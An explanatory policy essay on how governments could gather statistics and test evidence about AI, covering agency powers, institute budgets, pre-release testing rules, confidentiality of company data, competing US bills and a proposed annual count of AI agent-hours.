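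The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) can also compel answers, but it had to abandon one survey because it rushed the approval process. In January 2024 it obtained emergency approval to survey cryptocurrency miners, whose sites are much like data centres, without the usual months of public comment. A mining company and a Texas trade group sued, and a judge halted the survey. By March the agency had agreed to destroy the answers it had collected and start again. In 2026 it approached data centres more cautiously, with pilot surveys in Texas, Washington State and northern Virginia.

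Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) receives aggregated data voluntarily from payment companies and can order businesses to supply specific figures under the Digital Economy Act 2017, as *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) points out. Voluntary agreements are quicker to set up and easier to change, but under them the government learns most from the companies it has good relations with.

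The power to demand records does not help regulators if nobody has collected the evidence they need. The Tamiflu trial reports, for example, could not settle whether the drug kept people out of hospital, because nobody had run a large enough trial. The Royal Statistical Society's *AI regulation needs statistics* (2026) therefore recommends that regulators be able to make firms generate evidence, such as by testing how reliable an AI tutor's guidance is. Without such a requirement, firms often have little incentive to look for harms in their own products.

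### Whom to ask, and in what words

A survey draws its sample from a list, which statisticians call the sampling frame. The US Census Bureau keeps a register of businesses built largely from tax records, so it knows which firms have not answered its questions about AI. The EU had no such list of data centres, so its estimate that a third had reported is uncertain. Nobody has a list of the companies that run AI agents, the systems that carry out tasks by themselves. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, proposed a public registry of leading AI developers, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The registry would cover the handful of companies that build the most advanced models, but not their customers.

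The questions also have to stay the same, as the Census Bureau's change of one phrase showed. If an agency must change them, it can run both versions together for a while. Before the United States redesigned its monthly employment survey in 1994, it tried the new questionnaire on a separate sample of about 12,000 households a month for a year and a half. The comparison suggested that the new form would raise the measured unemployment rate by about half a percentage point. When the separate sample later answered the old questionnaire, the results showed that most of the difference came from the sample and that the effect of the new wording was close to zero. A parallel run is expensive and can still mislead, but it gives statisticians data they can reanalyse.

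### Budgets and staff

Britain's AISI had a budget of about £66 million for 2025–26, and in the June 2025 spending review the government promised it £240 million for the years after that. It employs more than 100 technical staff. Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American institute in the 2026 financial year, and the institute has employed dozens of people. The US government has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

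ARC Prize's most expensive run of GPT-6 Astra on one benchmark cost almost $50,000. At that price, running a single model five times on each of 20 benchmarks would cost about $5 million, half of the American institute's $10 million allocation. Most tests are much cheaper, and developers can lend computing power, but an institute that relies on such loans depends on the companies it is testing.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a blueprint for federal regulation, argues that an agency can enforce a requirement to test models before release only to the extent that it has the people and tools to keep up with every release. It adds that, with roughly five leading developers, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. OpenAI accepts in its own blueprint that the federal government has resources no company can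 replicate, including classified intelligence and weapons expertise.

Drug regulation is an example of a larger system. The FDA spends more than $2 billion a year regulating human drugs, and fees from drug companies cover roughly two thirds of that. The fees are a weakness because the agency has to renegotiate them with industry every five years, but a company cannot choose its reviewer or withhold a fee because it disliked a decision.

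In Britain the shortage is mainly in the regulators that oversee AI in their own fields, such as health or finance. In *AI policy and the role of statistics in evaluation and regulation* (2026), a letter to the minister for AI, the Royal Statistical Society warned that the regulatory framework had developed faster than the ability to evaluate AI systems. The society has a professional interest in the hiring of statisticians, but benchmark scores are hard to interpret, which probably supports its case.

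### Thirty days with a model

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, created a federal procedure for early access to AI models. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), officials build a secret benchmark of a model's ability to attack computer networks. If a model passes a secret threshold, the government asks participating developers for up to 30 days with it before they give it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Thirty days is much longer than OpenAI reportedly allowed its testers in 2025, but some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities took twice the 30 days to surface.

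The order's weak point is that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and no outsider can catch a mistake. The federation proposes involving government-funded research centres whose contracts restrict outside work, so that they do not depend on developers for money. The agencies would still make the final decision. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group ARI, complains that the administration regularly prevents model releases on unspecified criteria. A developer whose release is blocked this way cannot tell whether its model failed a test or an official was annoyed with the company.

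Officials have to keep the test questions secret, but they can still publish the number of runs, the test setup, the scoring rule and the margin of error. They can also release old questions after replacing them.

### Secrets and small numbers

American law already protects the data that companies give to statistical agencies. An official who discloses confidential statistical records can face up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. Approved researchers can work on the individual records in secure rooms, and staff check every table before it leaves the room.

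Company data on AI is harder to keep confidential because a few companies account for most of the activity. Suppose three developers' agents ran for 60, 30 and 10 million hours, and an agency published only the total of 100 million. The company with 30 million could subtract its own figure and learn that its larger rival had at most 70 million, which is within 17 per cent of the truth. A rule requiring at least four contributors, like the robot federation's, would not help if the fourth company's agents had run for only a few thousand hours. Agencies therefore also check how closely one contributor could estimate another's figure, and withhold the total if the estimate would be too accurate. As a result, the public may see the least detail where a few companies dominate.

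### When official figures go wrong

Publishing revisions can expose a statistics agency to political attack, as happened to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The bureau revises each month's job count twice as late replies arrive, and once a year it corrects the series against tax records that cover nearly every employer. On 1 August 2025 it cut its figures for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs. President Trump accused the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, of rigging the numbers, offered no evidence and dismissed her the same day. Career staff compile the figures, and former commissioners explained that the head of the bureau sees them only once they are finished.

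In September 2025, after its commissioner was dismissed, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics still published its preliminary annual correction under an acting head, removing 911,000 jobs from the year to March 2025. The risk is that a later commissioner, remembering the dismissal, will find reasons to revise less. Outsiders would have some chance of noticing, because the tax records exist whatever the bureau publishes and private payroll companies also count jobs, but they would have no such second source for checking a secret AI benchmark.

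Britain neglected its Labour Force Survey, from which the ONS calculates unemployment. The response rate fell from nearly half to about 17 per cent in ten years, and in October 2023 the ONS suspended the figures. They returned in February 2024 with the label "official statistics in development". Meanwhile, the Bank of England set interest rates without reliable figures for how many people were in work. A replacement survey is years late.

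AI institutes may be more exposed to political pressure than either statistical agency. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). The centre was already part of the Commerce Department, and AISI is also part of a ministry. By contrast, Britain's statistics authority answers to Parliament, and since 2017 the ONS has refused to show ministers its figures before publication.

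Official statistics are not necessarily independent, but governments have some known ways to protect their independence. Ministers can give an AI institute a fixed budget, a head whom they cannot easily dismiss and a publication calendar. This does not guarantee good numbers, as the UK's Labour Force Survey shows. But the Office for National Statistics published the survey's falling response rates, so everyone could see why the figures had become unreliable. Consultancies and investors rarely disclose the response rates of their surveys.

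### What the proposals would measure

In their 2021 paper "Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development", Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark proposed that governments track the technology as it develops. They suggested starting with small projects, such as competitions that measure progress in one field and counts of research by origin. Clark co-founded Anthropic that same year, and the company now holds much of the information he wanted governments to collect.

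Stein and colleagues list figures that governments should request about AI models after release, including how much AI each industry uses and how often models use tools such as a web browser. They want governments to link these figures to incident reports. They acknowledge that companies would object to sharing usage by sector, on the grounds that it reveals gaps in the market to competitors. Their proposal is the closest to ordinary statistics and the easiest to start, because the companies that run the models already hold most of the data.

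A 2023 report by Stein and Dunlop for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, used drug regulation as its model. It suggested that developers should satisfy a regulator before release and keep supplying information afterwards. The Royal Statistical Society also distrusts one-off approval, because models change and behave differently with different users. It wants firms to test whether an updated model is as good as the old one before they switch, and some part of government to look for uses of AI that no regulator covers.

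The economists Diane Coyle and John Lourenze Poquiz asked in 2025 how AI would show up in the national accounts, from which governments calculate economic growth. For example, when a firm writes software for its own use, statisticians usually value it at what it cost to produce. If AI agents cut that cost from $1 million to $200,000, measured investment falls by $800,000, although the firm has the same program. Statisticians would need to know how much firms use AI and how it affects prices, and institutes that test models cannot provide that information.

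In Congress, Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December 2026, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act a day later. Representative Lori Trahan had already revised her FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

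| Bill | Who tests the models | Rules on release |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators placed inside companies | Models must meet federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Developers need approval first |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal standards |

For measurement, the SAFE AI Act has the best design. Evaluators inside a company could test models before the company uses them internally, and might have seen a model such as GPT-6.1 Astra that never went on sale. By a rough calculation, twenty evaluators at each of five developers, at $250,000 per evaluator, would cost $25 million a year, two and a half times what Congress gave the American institute for 2026. The bill's worst feature is the timetable, because most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

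American regulators have long placed staff inside nuclear plants and large banks, with mixed results. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally moves its resident inspectors to another site after seven years to keep them from growing too close to the operator. Finance professor David Beim's 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found its examiners too deferential to the banks they supervised. AI companies could offer government evaluators much higher salaries, which would make such deference more likely.

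Supporters of private verifiers argue that the technology moves too fast for fixed rules. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes the idea, called for "a competitive market of independent verifiers" in a statement published by Capitol Releases. The difficulty is who pays them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes an experiment in which the state assigned auditors at random to some factories, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

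Private verifiers can work if developers do not choose them. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has told leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. These auditors would be in the same position as the ordinary auditors in Gujarat, who were hired by the firms they audited. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have required Congress's audit office to report annually on whether the verifiers stayed independent, which is a good safeguard but a slow one.

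The government would also need its own evidence in court. Under the July version, the commerce secretary could issue an emergency order against a model but would have to justify it at a hearing if the developer objected, according to the summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). A secretary with only the developer's test results would have a hard time contradicting the developer.

A much narrower bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct the American institute to track how much AI research AI systems can do on their own, according to Rep. Whitesides's office. Congress could pass it without settling the argument about licences.

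### Whether to wait for evidence

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues against requiring strong evidence before governments regulate AI, because the companies hold most of the evidence and decide what to publish. If regulation has to wait for proof of harm, companies benefit from not looking for it. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for decades by calling for more research. The paper therefore recommends that the first rules produce information, through measures such as registering models and reporting incidents.

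In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues warn that rules based on guesswork can target the wrong risk and still impose costs. They also want governments to speed up the production of evidence through incentives for testing before release, more disclosure, monitoring of harm and protection for outside researchers.

The two groups would probably vote for the same reporting law, but they disagree about whether a government should limit AI development while the reports come in. The case for acting early depends on the rule. Weak evidence is enough to justify a duty to report, because reporting costs a large company little and lawmakers can repeal the duty. A licence can delay a useful product for months, so it needs a stronger case unless the possible harm is too large to put right later. The SAFE AI Act contains both kinds of rule,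 and its supporters need to defend each separately.

Drug regulation supports Casper's view that law can come before evidence. Companies ran the antidepressant trials because they could not sell the drugs without them. Still, a reporting rule can produce nothing useful, as happened when New York asked employers to tick a box about automation.

### A yearly count of AI agents

No government knows how many AI agents are at work in its economy. An agency could publish an annual figure with the tools described above, though "how many" needs care. A company can start a thousand agents and stop them all within a minute, so a count of agents on one day means little. Hours of work are steadier:

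average number of agents at work = agent-hours in the year ÷ 8,760

Because there are 8,760 hours in a year, 8.76 million agent-hours amount to 1,000 agents running day and night.

A system would count as an agent if it uses tools that can change something outside the conversation, such as a file or a bank account, and takes at least ten steps without a message from a person. A chatbot that only searches the web would not qualify. The ten-step threshold is arbitrary, so the agency should also publish the result for fifty steps to show how much the choice matters. Ten agents working in parallel for an hour would count as ten agent-hours, excluding any time spent waiting for a human reply.

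The host, meaning the company whose computers run the model, would report. If a bank buys a service from a software firm that uses Claude on Amazon's servers, only Amazon would report the work, so it would be counted once instead of three times. Every host earning more than, say, $100 million a year from running AI models would have to file a return, perhaps thirty companies in the United States. Hosts would break down the hours by the customer's industry and region. These returns would miss businesses that run open models on their own machines, so the Census Bureau would add a few questions to its compulsory annual survey of businesses.

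Two checks would follow. Officials working at the host's offices would take 2,000 random sessions, with longer sessions more likely to be drawn, and see whether each met the definition. They would need the log of tools used and not the text. If 8 per cent failed, the margin of error would be about 1.2 percentage points. The agency would also ask a few hundred large customers for their own logs, to find work that the hosts had missed. With invented figures, the sum looks like this:

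| Step | Agent-hours, millions |
|---|---|
| Hosts' returns | 900 |
| After removing the 8% that fail the definition | 828 |
| After allowing for hosts catching only 90% of customers' hours | 920 |
| Plus agents on businesses' own machines, from the survey | 180 |
| Total | 1,100 |

That would be about 126,000 agents working at any moment. The agency should publish every line of the table, because a reader who sees only the total cannot tell how much of it comes from adjustments.

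The agency would announce the release date a year ahead and would not show ministers the figures before that date. It would withhold any total that would let one host estimate another's figure, as in the example of the three developers, and give approved researchers access to the returns in a secure room. If it changed the definition, it would publish figures under both the old and new definitions for a year and list every revision to earlier figures.

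Thirty staff at $200,000 each would cost $6 million a year, and the survey questions, secure computers and customer checks might double that. The count would then cost the government about $12 million a year, less than a tenth of the EIA's annual budget of roughly $135 million. The hosts might spend another $12 million or so on their returns. These rough figures could easily be wrong by half.

The measure would miss agents on home computers and some on servers abroad. An hour is also a poor unit of work, because a newer model may do in an hour what an older one did in a day. The robot federation's count has a similar problem, since it treats small and large arms alike. The longest delay would come at the beginning, because compulsory reporting would need a new law or at least the full round of public comment that the EIA tried to skip.

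The official figures would still be out of date when published. A yearly average describes roughly the middle of the year, and the checks would take until the following summer. If the use of agents doubled every six months, actual use on the day of publication would be about four times the official figure. The agency could publish the hosts' unchecked totals every quarter and keep the full calculation for the annual release, provided that it labelled the quarterly totals as provisional and reported how far off they had been the year before.
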